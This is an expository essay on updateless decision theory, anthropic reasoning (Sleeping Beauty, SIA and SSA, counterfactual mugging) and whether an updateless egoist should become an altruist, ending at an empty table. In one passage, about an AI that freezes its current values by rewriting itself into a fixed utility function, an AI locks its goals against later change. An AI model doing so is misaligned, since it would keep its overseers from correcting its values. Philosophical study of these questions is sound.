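# Updateless decision theory and the choice between egoism and altruism when you do not know which observer you are

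## Choosing a policy before knowing who you are

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose when it is uncertain what its choice will lead to. The usual advice is to maximise expected utility. For each act, the agent multiplies the value of every possible outcome by its probability and adds up the products, then chooses the act with the largest total. Most theories use the agent's current probabilities, which reflect everything it has seen so far. Updateless decision theory (UDT) instead uses the probabilities the agent held before it had seen anything.

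The two approaches agree in most everyday choices, but they can disagree when an agent is unsure who it is, and the difference may affect how a selfish agent should choose. Suppose the world contains many observers, meaning conscious beings that can ask where and who they are. An agent that cares only about itself must settle on a plan without using any evidence about which observer it is. One argument is that it should plan as an altruist would, because any observer the plan sacrifices might turn out to be the agent. Critics can answer that a selfish agent may stick to a plan made in advance and still care about only one observer, or that an agent should take account of who it is before choosing.

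### The updateless rule

An ordinary agent updates before it compares acts. It discards the possibilities that its observations rule out and rescales the probabilities of the rest so that they add up to one. A UDT agent instead compares policies, which are rules that assign an act to every observation the agent could make. For example, one policy is to take the umbrella if it is raining and leave it at home if it is dry. The agent scores each policy using the agent's prior, which is the probabilities it gives to possible worlds before observing anything, even that it exists.

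McAllister, in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, writes the rule out exactly. Let *f* be a policy, a map from observations to acts. Let *E* be a possible outcome, in the sense of a full history of everything the agent cares about, and let U(*E*) be the value the agent places on that history. M(*f*,*E*) is the probability that *E* comes about if the agent adopts *f*. The expected utility of the policy is then

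EU(*f*) = Σ M(*f*,*E*) U(*E*), with the sum running over all outcomes *E*.

The agent calculates this number for every available policy and calls the best one *f*\*. When it receives an observation *X*, it performs the act *f*\*(*X*). "Updateless" means only that the search for *f*\* takes no observation as an input.

The theory came out of discussions in 2009 on LessWrong, an online forum about rationality. According to *Timeline of decision theory*, a chronology that Issa Rice began, Vladimir Nesov posted the puzzle that motivates the theory on 19 March. Dai (2009) first stated the theory in general form on 13 August, in *Towards a New Decision Theory*, where he framed it as a question about what program an AI should run if it can read its own source code. The name came later. Dai has credited Nesov with the idea of solving the puzzle by not updating, and has said that he himself formulated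 the idea more clearly.

Dai's first version differed from the rule above by taking the observation as given and searching for the best single act, while allowing for that act's effect on any other computation that must give the same answer. In February 2010 Dai published a correction, with an example that shows why an agent needs to choose a policy instead. Someone copies an agent, gives one copy the number 1 and the other the number 2, and asks each to pick A or B without talking to the other. Each copy gets $10 if the picks differ and nothing if they match. A copy that weighs only its own act has to guess how the other's pick depends on it. A and B are equally good whether the other copy will match its pick or do the opposite, so it may as well take A. The other copy reasons its way to A too, and neither gets anything. An agent that weighs policies compares the four ways of assigning A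 or B to the two numbers. It settles on one of the two that give the copies different picks, and each copy, running the same calculation, carries out its part. McAllister labels the earlier version UDT1 and the corrected one UDT1.1. "UDT" from here on means the corrected one.

An agent using causal decision theory picks the act with the best expected effects. One using evidential decision theory picks the act with the best expected outcome, given that it performs that act. Both use updated probabilities. A UDT agent instead uses its prior probabilities to rank whole policies, and it takes into account everything that varies with its policy, including other people's predictions of it and the choices of its exact copies.

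Despite the name, a UDT agent does respond to evidence. Dai's example is an urn that holds five red balls and five white ones. The agent states the probability of red before each draw and is scored for accuracy. The policy with the best average score across all possible orders of drawing is to state the share of red among the remaining balls, so after a first red ball the agent answers 4/9, as an updating agent would. Its answers change because the best policy assigns different answers to different histories. The two kinds of agent behave differently only when what an agent does after one observation affects the outcome after another.

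Much of the difficulty lies in specifying M. To do so, an agent needs to know what would be different if its policy were different, including facts it cannot physically influence, such as the output of a distant computer running the same program. Dai calls the faculty that supplies these probabilities a "mathematical intuition" and leaves how it works as an open problem. The probabilities are fairly easy to work out for exact copies, but hard for agents that merely resemble each other.

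### Counterfactual mugging

Counterfactual mugging is the puzzle that separates UDT from its rivals. In *Counterfactual Mugging*, Nesov (2009) imagines a being called Omega that predicts people perfectly and never lies. Omega tells you that it tossed a fair coin, which landed tails, and asks you for $100. If the coin had landed heads, Omega would have given you $10,000, but only if it had predicted that you would pay the $100 on tails. You had not heard of this arrangement before, and you will never meet Omega again.

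By the prior, with heads and tails equally likely, the two policies come out as follows:

EU(pay on tails) = ½ × (−$100) + ½ × $10,000 = $4,950

EU(refuse on tails) = ½ × $0 + ½ × $0 = $0

Once an agent updates on the coin having landed tails, heads has probability zero and the $10,000 drops out of the calculation. Paying costs $100 and refusing costs nothing, so an agent that updates before choosing will refuse, but a UDT agent will still pay.

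Nesov rules out the obvious reasons to pay. The deal is unique and nothing else in the world depends on it, so paying earns no goodwill. He also stipulates that the coin is deterministic and lands the same way in practically every branch of reality, if reality has branches, so you cannot tell yourself that another version of you is enjoying the money. If you had known of the deal beforehand, you could have signed a contract that fined you $1,000 for refusing Omega, which would have made paying cheaper than refusing. Since you did not know, only the way you make decisions can make you pay.

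One reader objected that the toss is over and that giving up $100 now cannot raise anyone's chance of winning $10,000. That is true, and a defender of UDT can accept it. The $4,950 is the value of a policy. It shows only that agents who pay do better on average, over both ways the coin could land, than agents who refuse. It does not settle whether an agent who already knows how the coin landed has reason to follow the better policy. The example does show that the agent that updates is unstable in a way. If it had learned of the deal the night before, it would have spent up to $4,950 on a device that forced it to pay. Philosophers call an agent reflectively consistent if it would not choose to replace its own values or decision procedure. In this example, the UDT agent is reflectively consistent and the updating agent is not.

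The result also depends heavily on the prior. With Nesov's sums, paying is the better policy as long as the prior probability of heads is above 1 in 101, so the coin could be heavily biased towards tails without changing the answer. The range of beings you might meet has a larger effect. Another reader proposed "No-mega", who gives $10,000 to anyone who would have refused Omega. If you will meet one of the two but don't yet know which, paying Omega is the better policy only if the chance of meeting No-mega is below about 33 percent. An updateless agent therefore needs a prior view of which situations are likely, rather than a rule to pay whoever asks, and it may not revise that view merely because one of those situations has occurred.

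### Sleeping Beauty and her copies

Someone facing Omega knows who and where they are. But Elga (2000) points out in *Self-locating belief and the Sleeping Beauty problem* that a person can be unsure about their own place in the world as well as about what the world is like. A traveller who has memorised the map of a city and then wakes on an unmarked street has this self-locating uncertainty, because they know the city's layout but not where they are in it.

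Elga's problem combines both kinds of doubt. Researchers put Sleeping Beauty to sleep on Sunday and toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they wake her once, on Monday. If it lands tails, they wake her on Monday, give her a drug that erases her memory of waking, and wake her again on Tuesday. Each time she wakes, she doesn't know what day it is or how the coin landed. How confident should she be that it landed heads?

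*Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs* (Armstrong, 2017) also describes a version of this problem called the incubator, which has no Sunday and no drug. A machine tosses the coin and creates one person on heads, or two identical people in separate, identical rooms on tails. Each person wakes up knowing how the machine works but not which room they are in. The probabilities have the same structure, but nobody existed beforehand who could have made a plan.

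Two rules for reasoning about such cases dominate the literature. Under the self-sampling assumption (SSA), you keep the ordinary probabilities for what the world is like, and within each world you reason as if you were a random draw from the observers who actually exist there and belong to your reference class, the set of observers from which you treat yourself as drawn. For Beauty, this class can be all her wakings in the experiment. Under the self-indication assumption (SIA), you reason as if you were a random draw from all possible observers, across every world that might be actual.

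SSA leads to a credence of 1/2 in heads. Beauty's credence in heads was 1/2 on Sunday, and she learns nothing about the coin by waking, because she already knew she would wake at least once. She splits her 1/2 credence in tails evenly between Monday and Tuesday, so each gets 1/4. SIA leads to a credence of 1/3 in heads. Beauty could be in any of three indistinguishable wakings, and each belongs to a world with a prior probability of 1/2. The three wakings therefore have equal weight and get 1/3 each, and only one of them is a heads waking.

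| Where Beauty might be | Credence under SSA | Credence under SIA |
|---|---|---|
| Heads, Monday | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| Tails, Monday | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| Tails, Tuesday | 1/4 | 1/3 |

The gap between SSA and SIA widens with the number of copies. If tails led the incubator to create 99 people instead of two, a person who woke up would still assign heads a probability of 1/2 under SSA, but only 1/100 under SIA, because SIA weights each world by its number of observers.

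Repeating the experiment does not settle which rule is right because, as Armstrong observes, the frequency of heads depends on whether one counts runs or wakings, and the rules differ over which to count. In a thousand runs, about 500 coins land heads, which accounts for half of the runs but only a third of the roughly 1,500 wakings. Ordinary updating also cannot satisfy both of two intuitions, that Beauty should give heads 1/2 on waking and that she should give it 1/2 once someone tells her it is Monday. Under SSA, learning that it is Monday raises her credence in heads from 1/2 to 2/3, and under SIA it raises it from 1/3 to 1/2. Bostrom (2007), in *Sleeping beauty and self-location*, rejects both the 1/2 and the 1/3 answer on waking in favour of a hybrid. SSA and SIA each have consequences elsewhere that many philosophers find hard to accept.

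UDT lets Beauty act without first settling the dispute. She has the same evidence at every waking, so any policy she adopts assigns the same act to all of them. Her decisions are therefore linked and cannot vary independently. She can choose a policy by considering what would happen in each world if she followed it at every waking, using the coin's prior probability of 1/2. She does not need to form a credence about what day it is. *Another attempt to explain UDT*, a LessWrong post of November 2010, summarizes the idea as "You're all your copies at once." Armstrong's own theory, which he describes as UDT applied to self-locating problems, likewise uses only the odds of the coin, the fact that the copies are identical, and Beauty's utility function, all of which both camps accept.

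### Egoists, altruists and the word "I"

The best policy depends heavily on the utility function. Even the amount Beauty should stake on a bet about the coin depends on whether she cares about the winnings from her other awakenings.

An egoist's final preferences, the things it wants for their own sake, concern only its own welfare. Egoists can still be generous when helping others benefits themselves. An altruist gives others' welfare the same weight as its own, and may either add up everyone's welfare or average it. This choice matters when the number of people can vary. For example, two people with 6 units of welfare each have a higher total than one person with 10 units (12 versus 10) but a lower average (6 versus 10).

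Armstrong points out that egoism is an indexical preference, meaning that it takes a word such as "my", "I" or "here" to state it, so identical agents in different places want different things. Two nationalists may both believe "my country right or wrong" and still end up on opposite sides of a war because they live in different countries. In the same way, two perfect copies who each think "everything to me!" disagree about who should get the chocolate.

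Armstrong's own example uses chocolate. Leaving the coin aside, suppose that Beauty will certainly wake on both days, with the drug in between. On Monday she can have one chocolate and get none on Tuesday, or give it up and get three on Tuesday. An altruist prefers to give it up, whether she compares the sums (three against one) or the averages (1.5 against 0.5). An egoist who cares only about her present waking, and who knows that it is Monday, keeps the chocolate, but on Tuesday she wishes she had given it up.

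In the updateless rule, U(*E*) gives a value to a whole history and M(*f*,*E*) gives it a probability, but even a complete history has no label that marks one of the wakings as "me". An egoist needs that label, though an altruist doesn't, and UDT requires her to rank policies before she has used the evidence that would supply it. In Beauty's case, one could at least consult the woman who went to sleep on Sunday and would have to live through both days. The people in the incubator have no such predecessor, and neither does anyone who tries to choose from a standpoint before their own existence. This leaves open which policy an egoist should want if she might be any observer.

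## The case that an updateless agent should be an altruist

Two arguments lead from the updateless standpoint to altruism. In the first, the agent is an egoist with an equal chance of being each observer, and generosity is the policy that best serves its own interests. The second, which doesn't involve chances, is that people become selfish by learning who they are, so an agent that returned to the values it had before it learned anything would care about everyone. Dai supplied the main material for both arguments but doesn't claim that either is a proof.

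### An equal chance of being either copy

Dai's copying case appears in the comments on his LessWrong post *Where do selfish values come from?*. You are about to be copied. Afterwards one of the two copies will choose between 1 unit of pleasure for itself and 2 units for the other copy. Suppose that you are an egoist and that, before the copying, you think you are equally likely to end up as either one. The two policies then have these expected values:

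EU(take the 1) = ½ × 1 + ½ × 0 = 0.5

EU(give the 2) = ½ × 0 + ½ × 2 = 1

Before the copying, an egoist wants the chooser to be generous, whichever copy that turns out to be. Afterwards the chooser knows that it is the chooser, so if it is still an egoist, it takes 1 unit for itself rather than giving away 2. Dai concludes that an egoist who saw this coming would want to turn itself into some other kind of agent first. A UDT agent doesn't need to, because it keeps to the policy that ranked highest beforehand.

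A reader suggested that counterfactual mugging has no right answer, and asked whether anything else was wrong with the kind of selfish agent Dai described. Dai thought the copying case might be easier to accept than counterfactual mugging. If you pay Omega when the coin lands tails, nobody receives the $10,000, which Omega gives only on heads. In the copying case, the other copy exists and enjoys the 2 units, so someone who refuses to pay Omega because the benefit never comes about cannot object to generosity for that reason.

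The calculation also works for larger groups. Take an invented case with N observers, exactly one of whom will get the chance to give up c units of welfare. If that observer does so, the others gain B units between them. An egoist who doesn't know which observer it is has a 1/N chance of being the giver and an (N − 1)/N chance of being one of the others, who gain B/(N − 1) each on average. Compared with keeping the c units, a policy of giving is worth

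(1/N) × (−c) + ((N − 1)/N) × B/(N − 1) = (B − c)/N

This is positive whenever B exceeds c. If there are 100 observers, and one of them can give up 10 units so that the rest gain a total of 30, the policy is worth 0.2 units to each of them beforehand, although the one who gives ends up 10 units worse off. For fixed B and c, this value shrinks as the number of observers grows but stays positive.

An altruist who adds up everyone's welfare would give on the same condition, and so would one who averages it, as long as the policy doesn't change the number of observers. The egoist is also indifferent to how the others divide the gain, so 30 units for one person are as good as 30 units spread over 99. By the same reasoning, it wouldn't take 10 units for itself if the others would lose 30 as a result, and it wouldn't give up 10 units so that they could gain 9. The arithmetic is simple here because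 only one observer ever has a choice. When many observers choose, the result also depends on how their decisions are linked.

### Values before the first observation

*Where do selfish values come from?* is mostly about how anyone could build a selfish agent. Dai describes three designs.

The simplest kind of selfish agent has a utility function that depends only on what it perceives. Dai's example is AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal learner that no real computer could run. Such an agent is selfish because it values nothing outside its own experience. One reader thought that human selfishness was no more mysterious than this, since each of us is wired into our own nervous system and feels only our own pain. Dai agreed that this was one possible explanation but said that it led to trouble. In the copying case, a perception-based agent takes the 1, even though it wanted the opposite beforehand.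 It also refuses to pay Omega, as any updating egoist does once it knows that the coin landed tails.

Another design has a fixed utility function that contains a detailed description of one individual, which the agent's maker puts in at the start. The agent values the welfare of whoever fits the description in every possible history, so it can pay Omega for purely selfish reasons and has no wish to alter itself. Such an egoist has a good answer to the argument for altruism, but Dai doubts that people are like this, because nobody is born with a detailed description of themselves in their brain.

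The design that leads to altruism is an agent that starts out caring about everyone and, each time it makes an observation, stops caring about anyone who has not made the same one. Suppose four people wake in dark rooms that are identical except that two have red walls, two have blue, and each has a different number painted on the ceiling. In the dark, all four have observed the same things, so each of them cares about all four. When the lights come on, a woman who sees red walls stops caring about the two people who see blue ones. When she reads her number, she stops caring about the other person in a red room and cares only about herself. She would now refuse to give up 1 unit so that someone in a blue room gained 3, though in the dark she would have wanted whoever was in her position to agree. Such an agent refuses Omega for a similar reason, because on seeing tails it stops caring about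 the version of itself that sees heads.

Dai then considers what such an agent would do about its own shifting values. An AI would judge by its current values. It would expect further observations to narrow its concern, so it would protect those values by turning itself into an agent with a fixed utility function. If it had already become selfish, it would stay selfish. Dai thinks humans judge themselves by something else, which he calls "normativity" or "philosophy" and admits is mysterious. A person could conclude that letting observations change their values was a mistake, and could try to correct it by rewinding their values to an earlier state. The woman in the red room would care about two people again if she rewound to before she read her number, and about four if she rewound to before the lights came on. Dai points out that anyone who rewinds to before their first observation is no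 longer selfish.

The woman helps the people in the blue rooms because she has recovered a concern for them, and she never has to think that she might turn out to be one of them. An egoist who reasons from equal chances helps them only because she might have been in a blue room herself.

In the comments on *SUDT*, a 2014 post that sets out a simplified version of the theory, Dai later gave another reason to think that UDT and selfishness don't fit together. If you copy a UDT agent, he wrote, both copies will give copy 1 the same weight relative to copy 2, but if you copy a typical selfish human, each copy will care more about itself. One reader asked how an agent could coherently want copy A to care only about A and copy B to care only about B. The agent will want both copies to care about whatever it cared about before the copying.

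Others in the discussion doubted that a selfish agent would give up its selfishness so readily. It might prefer to let its future selves follow their own selfish preferences. It also loses its main motive for changing if agents with conflicting preferences can cooperate. It might even value being selfish, or value the existence of selfish agents. An egoist can therefore have reasons to stay selfish, though valuing the existence of selfish agents goes beyond concern for its own welfare.

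### Where the equal chances come from

The arithmetic of the copying case depends on the figure of 1/2, which doesn't come from a coin or any other random event. In counterfactual mugging, Omega's coin could land either way, so there are two possible histories, each with its own probability. Copying produces a single history with two people in it. Under the updateless rule, each of the chooser's two policies leads to one history with probability 1, and the policy's expected utility is that history's U(*E*).

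There are two ways to get 0.5 and 1 here. The first is to let U(*E*) be the average welfare of the two copies, who get 1 and 0 if the chooser takes the 1, and 0 and 2 if it gives the 2. But an agent that values histories by the average welfare of the people in them is already an altruist. The second is to label one person in each history as "I", so that "I am the chooser" and "I am the other copy" become separate possibilities, each with a prior probability of 1/2, and to count only the labelled person's welfare. An agent that does this is an egoist and gets the same totals, but it needs a reason to treat "I am the chooser" as a matter of chance, and another reason to make the chances equal.

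Schwarz (2025), in *Dynamic Rationality and Disproportionate Belief*, examines a related case in which a person's evidence makes it highly probable that the world contains two live copies of their brain, and they must consider whether they are a brain in a vat. Schwarz lists three assumptions that together entail that the probability of not being in the vat is about 1/2. The existence of the two copies is only one of them, so he doesn't derive the even split from the copying alone.

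Generosity can be the better policy in Dai's case even if the chances aren't exactly even. If *p* is your probability of being the chooser, taking the 1 is worth *p* and giving the 2 is worth 2(1 − *p*), so giving is better as long as *p* is below 2/3. In a large group, a small departure from even chances can matter more. Suppose there are 100 observers and a gift takes 10 units from the giver and yields 30. An egoist who spreads the rest of its probability evenly over the others should give only if its chance of being the giver is below about 2.9 percent. An even split puts that chance at 1 percent, but a slight suspicion that it will be the giver could raise it to 3 percent, and then it should keep its 10 units.

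In the copying case, an egoist can also do without probabilities, because there is an original who, before the copying, cares about whoever will continue her life. Both copies will, so she can add their pleasures together and compare 1 with 2. In the comments on *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever*, a post that Dai published in September 2023, one reader argued that it is always sensible to commit in advance to caring about your copies, and irrational not to. The reader compared this failure to hyperbolic discounting, in which someone plans to wait for a larger reward but takes a smaller one once it is close. In both cases copies of one agent disagree, though in hyperbolic discounting the copies exist at different times and here they exist at the same time. The reader thought that rational agents should be able to settle such disagreements by negotiating with themselves.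 In the formal theory that the reader works on, even agents that care only about their own observations value each other equally when several copies exist at once.

This is a good argument for being generous to your own copies, but it doesn't extend easily to anyone else. You and a stranger have no common predecessor who looked forward to both of your lives as her own. To include strangers, the egoist has to imagine a standpoint from before she was anyone in particular. At that point nobody has a future to care about, so the argument needs the labels and their equal probabilities after all. One of the main points in dispute is whether it makes sense to treat yourself as a random draw from all observers.

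### Whether the altruism was there from the start

An agent that rewinds its values returns to the values it began with. Dai's narrowing agent began by caring about everyone, but he stipulates that starting point only "for concreteness". If the agent had begun by caring only about people with red walls, rewinding would have made it care only about them again.

Human values may not have begun with universal concern either. One reader of *Where do selfish values come from?* used research in developmental psychology to sketch how people come to care about themselves. An infant first has to form the concept of a person, a being with both a body and a mind, and apply it to itself and others. It then learns concern for itself and for others at different rates, depending on how strongly it shares the feelings it sees in other people. Most people share those feelings only in part, so they grow up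 somewhat selfish. If this account is roughly right, a person who returned to her state before her first observation would have no concept of a person, and so no concern for anybody. She would no longer be selfish, as Dai says, but she would not be an altruist.

Another reader offered an evolutionary explanation, in which agents start with random preferences and the selfish ones tend to survive. Dai replied that he was assuming evolution had made us selfish and wanted to know how selfishness works as a decision procedure and what this implies about our values. That distinction is reasonable, but the proposal to rewind relies on a claim about what people valued before they had observed anything, and the history of their values is relevant to whether that claim is true.

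A defender of the argument could set this history aside and appeal to symmetry. Before it observes anything, an agent has no information that singles out one person for special treatment, so it should treat everyone alike. But an agent that cared about nobody would also treat everyone alike, and so would one that wished everybody equal harm. Symmetry can therefore support impartiality, but altruism also requires wanting people to do well.

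Dai has made a similar complaint about UDT itself. *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever* lists unsolved problems, the first of which is that indexical values are not reflectively consistent. Dai writes that UDT "solves" this problem (the quotation marks are his) by assuming that the agent has no such values. The assumption lies in the form of the utility function, which has no place for a label that marks one person as "me", so UDT agents do not favour themselves in the way that people do. Citing this as evidence against egoism is circular, because the choice of utility function excluded ordinary egoism before the agent considered any policy. Humans do seem to have indexical values, and Dai doesn't know what they should do about them.

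The form of the function doesn't require equal concern either. A UDT agent could give copy 1 a weight of 0.9 and copy 2 a weight of 0.1, provided that both copies use the same weights. If copy 1 is the chooser, taking the 1 is worth 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 and giving the 2 is worth 0.1 × 2 = 0.2, so both copies agree that copy 1 should take the 1. Dai's remark that the two copies care equally about copy 1 means that they agree on how much copy 1 matters, which can be far more than copy 2 does. Giving is the better policy only when the chooser's weight is below 2/3. The threshold for the chance of being the chooser is the same, because weights and probabilities enter the sum in the same way.

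*SUDT* gives an example in which changing the utility function reverses the answer. Omega tosses a coin that has a 1 in 1,000 chance of landing heads, and tells you that it landed heads. If you now choose H, Omega will create an AI that is good for humanity. If you choose T, Omega will destroy the world. Had the coin landed tails, Omega would have created the AI if it predicted you would choose T, and destroyed the world if it predicted H. A policy of choosing H therefore leads to the good future with probability 1/1,000, and a policy of choosing T with probability 999/1,000. An agent that values the good future equally in either world chooses T, even though this destroys the world it is in.

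A reader objected that the example does not allow for people who care more about their own world. The reader proposed separate utilities for good and bad futures in the decider's own world and in other worlds. If the decider cares nothing about other worlds, the tails world adds the same constant to the value of both policies, and H has the higher value. If the decider cares about them a little, H still has the higher value as long as the difference between a good and a bad future matters more than 999 times as much in the decider's own world. The reader thought that UDT did not settle the case by itself and might need an extra rule about utility functions, such as a ban on selfish terms or a veil of ignorance, which would make deciders choose without knowing who they are.

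*SUDT* answers that your values are part of the decision problem, and that a decision theory isn't meant to constrain them. Someone who cares about a good future only if they get to take part in it should choose H. This is a sensible view of what decision theories are for, but it largely concedes the charge of circularity, because UDT gives an altruistic answer only if you put altruistic values in.

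The author had two objections to a utility function that ignores every world except the one you observe. First, the author imagined having no conscious existence but still being able to influence the real world, and felt sure of still caring about what happened there. The second objection concerns cases in which your decision determines whether you exist. Ignoring a world means replacing the value of everything that happens in it with a constant. In counterfactual mugging, this leads to the same choice as updating does. But if one of your options would prevent you from existing, the size of the constant affects your choice, and the idea of updating doesn't determine that size. The reader's utility function is also odd because someone who held those values before the toss would, unlike an ordinary egoist, already be indifferent to their own fate if the coin landed tails. These are good reasons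 not to disguise updating as a set of values, but they don't show that it is a mistake to care more about yourself than about others.

### A lasting concern for one person

Nesov, who devised counterfactual mugging, questioned whether selfishness has to be unstable. In the comments on *Where do selfish values come from?* he said that Dai seemed to be using "selfish" to mean something like "not updateless". In a more usual sense, a selfish agent cares about the welfare of one particular individual, including versions of that individual in histories that did not happen. Nesov thought a reflectively consistent agent could easily have such a goal, even if the agent was not that individual. For example, a trustee who looks after one child's inheritance has a goal of this kind and needn't want a different one.

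Dai replied that by "selfish" he meant the way each human apparently cares about himself more than others. He said this needs an explanation because a person's brain can't contain a description of that person at birth. He had offered the failure to be updateless as a possible explanation of selfishness, not a definition. Dai's list of designs includes an agent with a fixed description of one individual, so he and Nesov agree that a stable concern for one person is possible, but they differ over how a human could have acquired one.

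Nesov suggested that a brain could use a pointer instead of a description. He compared it to a file offset, a number that gives the location of some data. The number doesn't describe the data. It works as long as it stays on the same computer, but on another it would point to something else. A human goal could likewise refer to whoever has that goal. This explains how someone could be selfish from birth, but it doesn't make the selfishness stable. If you copy the whole computer and the data on the two machines then diverge, the same offset will point to different data on each, just as two copies of an egoist want different things. To make the goal stable, the agent would have to use the pointer once and store a description of what it found. It would then be the agent with a fixed description, and if it did this before the copying, the description would fit both copies.

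Another reader's redescription of the narrowing agent threatens the case for rewinding. In this version, the agent has only ever had one goal, to be selfish, but has incomplete information about what this involves. It learns from its observations which of many possible agents it is. It would not want to freeze its values partway, because that would only preserve its best guess so far. The reader thought that this brought the design back to a fixed utility function. If so, the woman in the red room did not change her values when the lights came on, and rewinding them would mean ignoring what she has since learned about who she is. If Dai's description is right, her values did change, and she may have a mistake to correct. She makes the same choices either way, so we can't tell from her behaviour which description is true. The redescription also assigns a probability to each person she might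 be, which again raises the question of why those probabilities should be equal.

### How far to rewind

Someone who accepts the case for rewinding still has to decide how far back to go. Dai took up a version of this problem in March 2024, in the comments on *in defense of anthropically updating edt*, a post that defends updating on evidence about who you are. Suppose you are not yet sure that you should be updateless, and you resolve that if you ever become sure, you will adopt the prior you have today instead of the one you have by then. If that day comes, you might reflect that at 15 you would have made the same resolution about the prior you had then, if you had heard of the idea. It is a historical accident that you hadn't, and Dai could see nothing to stop you from acting as if you had. The same reasoning applies at earlier ages, so it has no obvious stopping point short of the first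 observation.

Another commenter asked whether you would endorse your ten-year-old self being able to fix your values permanently. Most people would not, because they think they have since learned something about what is worth wanting. Someone who rewinds her values would need to keep what she gained by growing up and discard only the partiality that came from finding out who she was, and it is not clear that anyone could separate the two. The post's author rejected rewinding values. Updating might look like a mistake to a hypothetical predecessor who had to choose a plan before knowing who he was, but the author did not share that predecessor's perspective and saw no reason to defer to it. The disagreement is partly about whether reason requires an agent to be stable over time.

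Dai ends *Where do selfish values come from?* with three options: we could freeze our selfish values as they are, rewind them, or keep our apparently irrational way of making decisions, perhaps because we value having one that isn't too alien. He wrote that he did not know what to conclude, except that selfishness may raise as many hard philosophical problems as altruism does. In 2023 he added that he was not sure UDT was even on the right track, and in the March 2024 exchange he said he was still in essentially the same position as when he wrote the original post.

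In 2024 Dai was puzzled by how rare selfish agents might become. Agents that can modify themselves will often have reason to stop updating and give up their indexical values, so most later agents may descend from ones that did. It seemed strange to him that updating could be correct if almost nobody did it, though he allowed that it might be correct for the few who still have indexical values. The post's author did not find this strange, because those other agents would have predecessors who had bound them not to update, and he had none. Dai considered the question open because a person's conscious mind does not run a decision theory with a well-defined utility function, so people cannot find the answer by applying their own decision theory. They have to rely on philosophical argument, and he did not know which prior, if any, it would finally support.

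## The case for an egoist who never updates

An egoist can fully accept updateless decision theory without becoming an altruist, because the theory ranks policies by whatever utility function the agent has. When the egoist reasons from the standpoint it had before its first observation, it sets aside its evidence about the world but still cares about itself in particular.

Suppose Sleeping Beauty and Snow White both exist for certain and care only about themselves. One of them will get the chance to give up 1 unit of welfare so that the other gains 3. If a fair coin picks the giver, both women want a policy of giving, because each expects to gain ½ × (−1) + ½ × 3 = 1 unit from it. If the rules make Beauty the giver whatever happens, she loses 1 unit for certain under that policy, so she refuses. An altruist would give in both versions. To persuade Beauty to give in the version without a coin,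 someone would have to convince her that she might have been Snow White. She can reply that she cares about Beauty, who was never going to be Snow White.

Beauty is then an egoist with a built-in description of one individual, a kind of egoist discussed in *Where do selfish values come from?* Such a description is easy to give while everyone has one body and one continuous life, but harder if a machine might duplicate the individual, or might create the duplicate and not the original. Armstrong's anthropic decision theory covers these cases, and what an egoist should do in them depends on whom she counts as herself.

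### A coupon that pays on tails

Armstrong turns the Sleeping Beauty problem into a bet. Each time Beauty wakes, a machine offers her a coupon that pays £1 if the coin landed tails, and she decides the most she would pay for it. Her utility is linear in money. The seller is an unconscious machine because an altruist would otherwise have to count the seller's profit. Her decisions are linked, so she buys every time or not at all. If she buys at price *x*, she loses *x* once on heads and gains 1 − *x* twice on tails.

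Suppose first that Beauty serves an impersonal cause, such as making as many paperclips as possible, and spends all her money on it. Buying is then worth

½ × (−*x*) + ½ × 2(1 − *x*) = 1 − 3*x*/2

which is positive as long as *x* is below 2/3. An altruist who adds up welfare gets the same result, because on tails two wakings each enjoy a gain of 1 − *x*. An altruist who averages welfare over the wakings counts that gain only once:

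½ × (−*x*) + ½ × (1 − *x*) = ½ − *x*

She should pay no more than 1/2, though her price would be higher if she also averaged over people outside the experiment.

These prices equal the credences in tails that SIA and SSA recommend, 2/3 and 1/2. But an agent who pays up to 2/3 need not believe in SIA, because, as Armstrong points out, different beliefs can lead to the same bets. An evidential decision theorist who follows SSA gives tails a credence of 1/2 and counts both purchases, since she will make the same choice at both wakings. If she cares about the combined winnings, she computes ½ × (−*x*) + ½ × 2(1 − *x*). A causal decision theorist who follows SIA gives tails a credence of 2/3 and counts only the purchase in front of her, so she computes ⅓ × (−*x*) + ⅔ × (1 − *x*). Both will pay up to 2/3. Some philosophers have defended SIA by constructing sets of bets on which a Beauty with other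 credences would lose money for certain. Armstrong replies that these arguments already assume something about how much Beauty cares, at each waking, about losses at the others.

In his 2023 list of unsolved problems, Dai questioned UDT's treatment of rival theories of how to reason about who you are as rival preferences, which seemed to him to sidestep the problem of self-location. He asked whether this treatment was right and, if so, where the preferences come from. An altruist can at least look for hers in ethics, where the choice between sums and averages is an old question. Calling herself selfish does not settle an egoist's preferences, because the coupon has two possible prices for her too.

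### Three principles

Armstrong derives the prices from three principles, in what he considers descending order of intuitiveness.

The principle of consistency over time is that an agent can commit itself to a future decision, unless its future self will have forgotten the commitment or will have different preferences. On Sunday, Beauty can work out that her cause does best if she buys below 2/3, and can commit to that price for both wakings. She cannot wait until Monday to commit her Tuesday self, because the drug will erase the commitment. The case for the principle is that people can exploit an agent whose preferences change predictably, by selling it something now that it will sell back for less later. An agent can prevent this by leaving money in escrow, making a public promise or simply resolving to be consistent.

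The people in the incubator have no Sunday on which to commit themselves, so Armstrong adds the principle that outside details are irrelevant. If identical agents face identical choices with the same consequences and probabilities, they should decide in the same way, however the situation came about. To support this, he imagines that Beauty takes another drug that erases her memories from before Monday but leaves her preferences and her knowledge of the experiment intact. Someone then offers to sell her the memories back just while she decides about the coupon. She shouldn't pay, because they wouldn't help her decide. The people in the incubator can therefore choose as if Beauty had planned for them on Sunday.

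This works well for agents with a common goal, because the imaginary planner can share it. It is less useful for egoists, since a planner for two egoists would have to care about one or both of them, and its advice would depend on whom it cared about.

Armstrong needs his remaining principle, that inside details are irrelevant, for selfish agents. It applies to two situations with the same setup and the same possible combinations of linked decisions. If each combination gives each agent the same utility in both situations, and all the agents know this, they should make the same decisions in both. A causal decision theorist could object that this requires Beauty to count decisions she does not cause. Armstrong replies that any agent, including a causal decision theorist, would want others and its own future copies to follow the principle. Selfish agents could therefore treat it as a deal that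 benefits them all. But wanting everyone to keep a deal doesn't always give an egoist a reason to keep it herself, so the prices for egoists have weaker support than the prices for altruists.

### The world in which someone else exists instead

To find the egoist's price, Armstrong calls the two possible people Sleeping Beauty and Snow White, who differ only in name. On heads the incubator creates one of them, with an equal chance of either, and on tails it creates both. The table shows Beauty's utility in each world if everyone who exists buys the coupon at price *x*. Snow White's utilities are the same with the names swapped. The last two rows give the expected utility and the price at which it falls to zero.

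| World | Prior probability | Sums welfare | Averages welfare | Physically selfish | Psychologically selfish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
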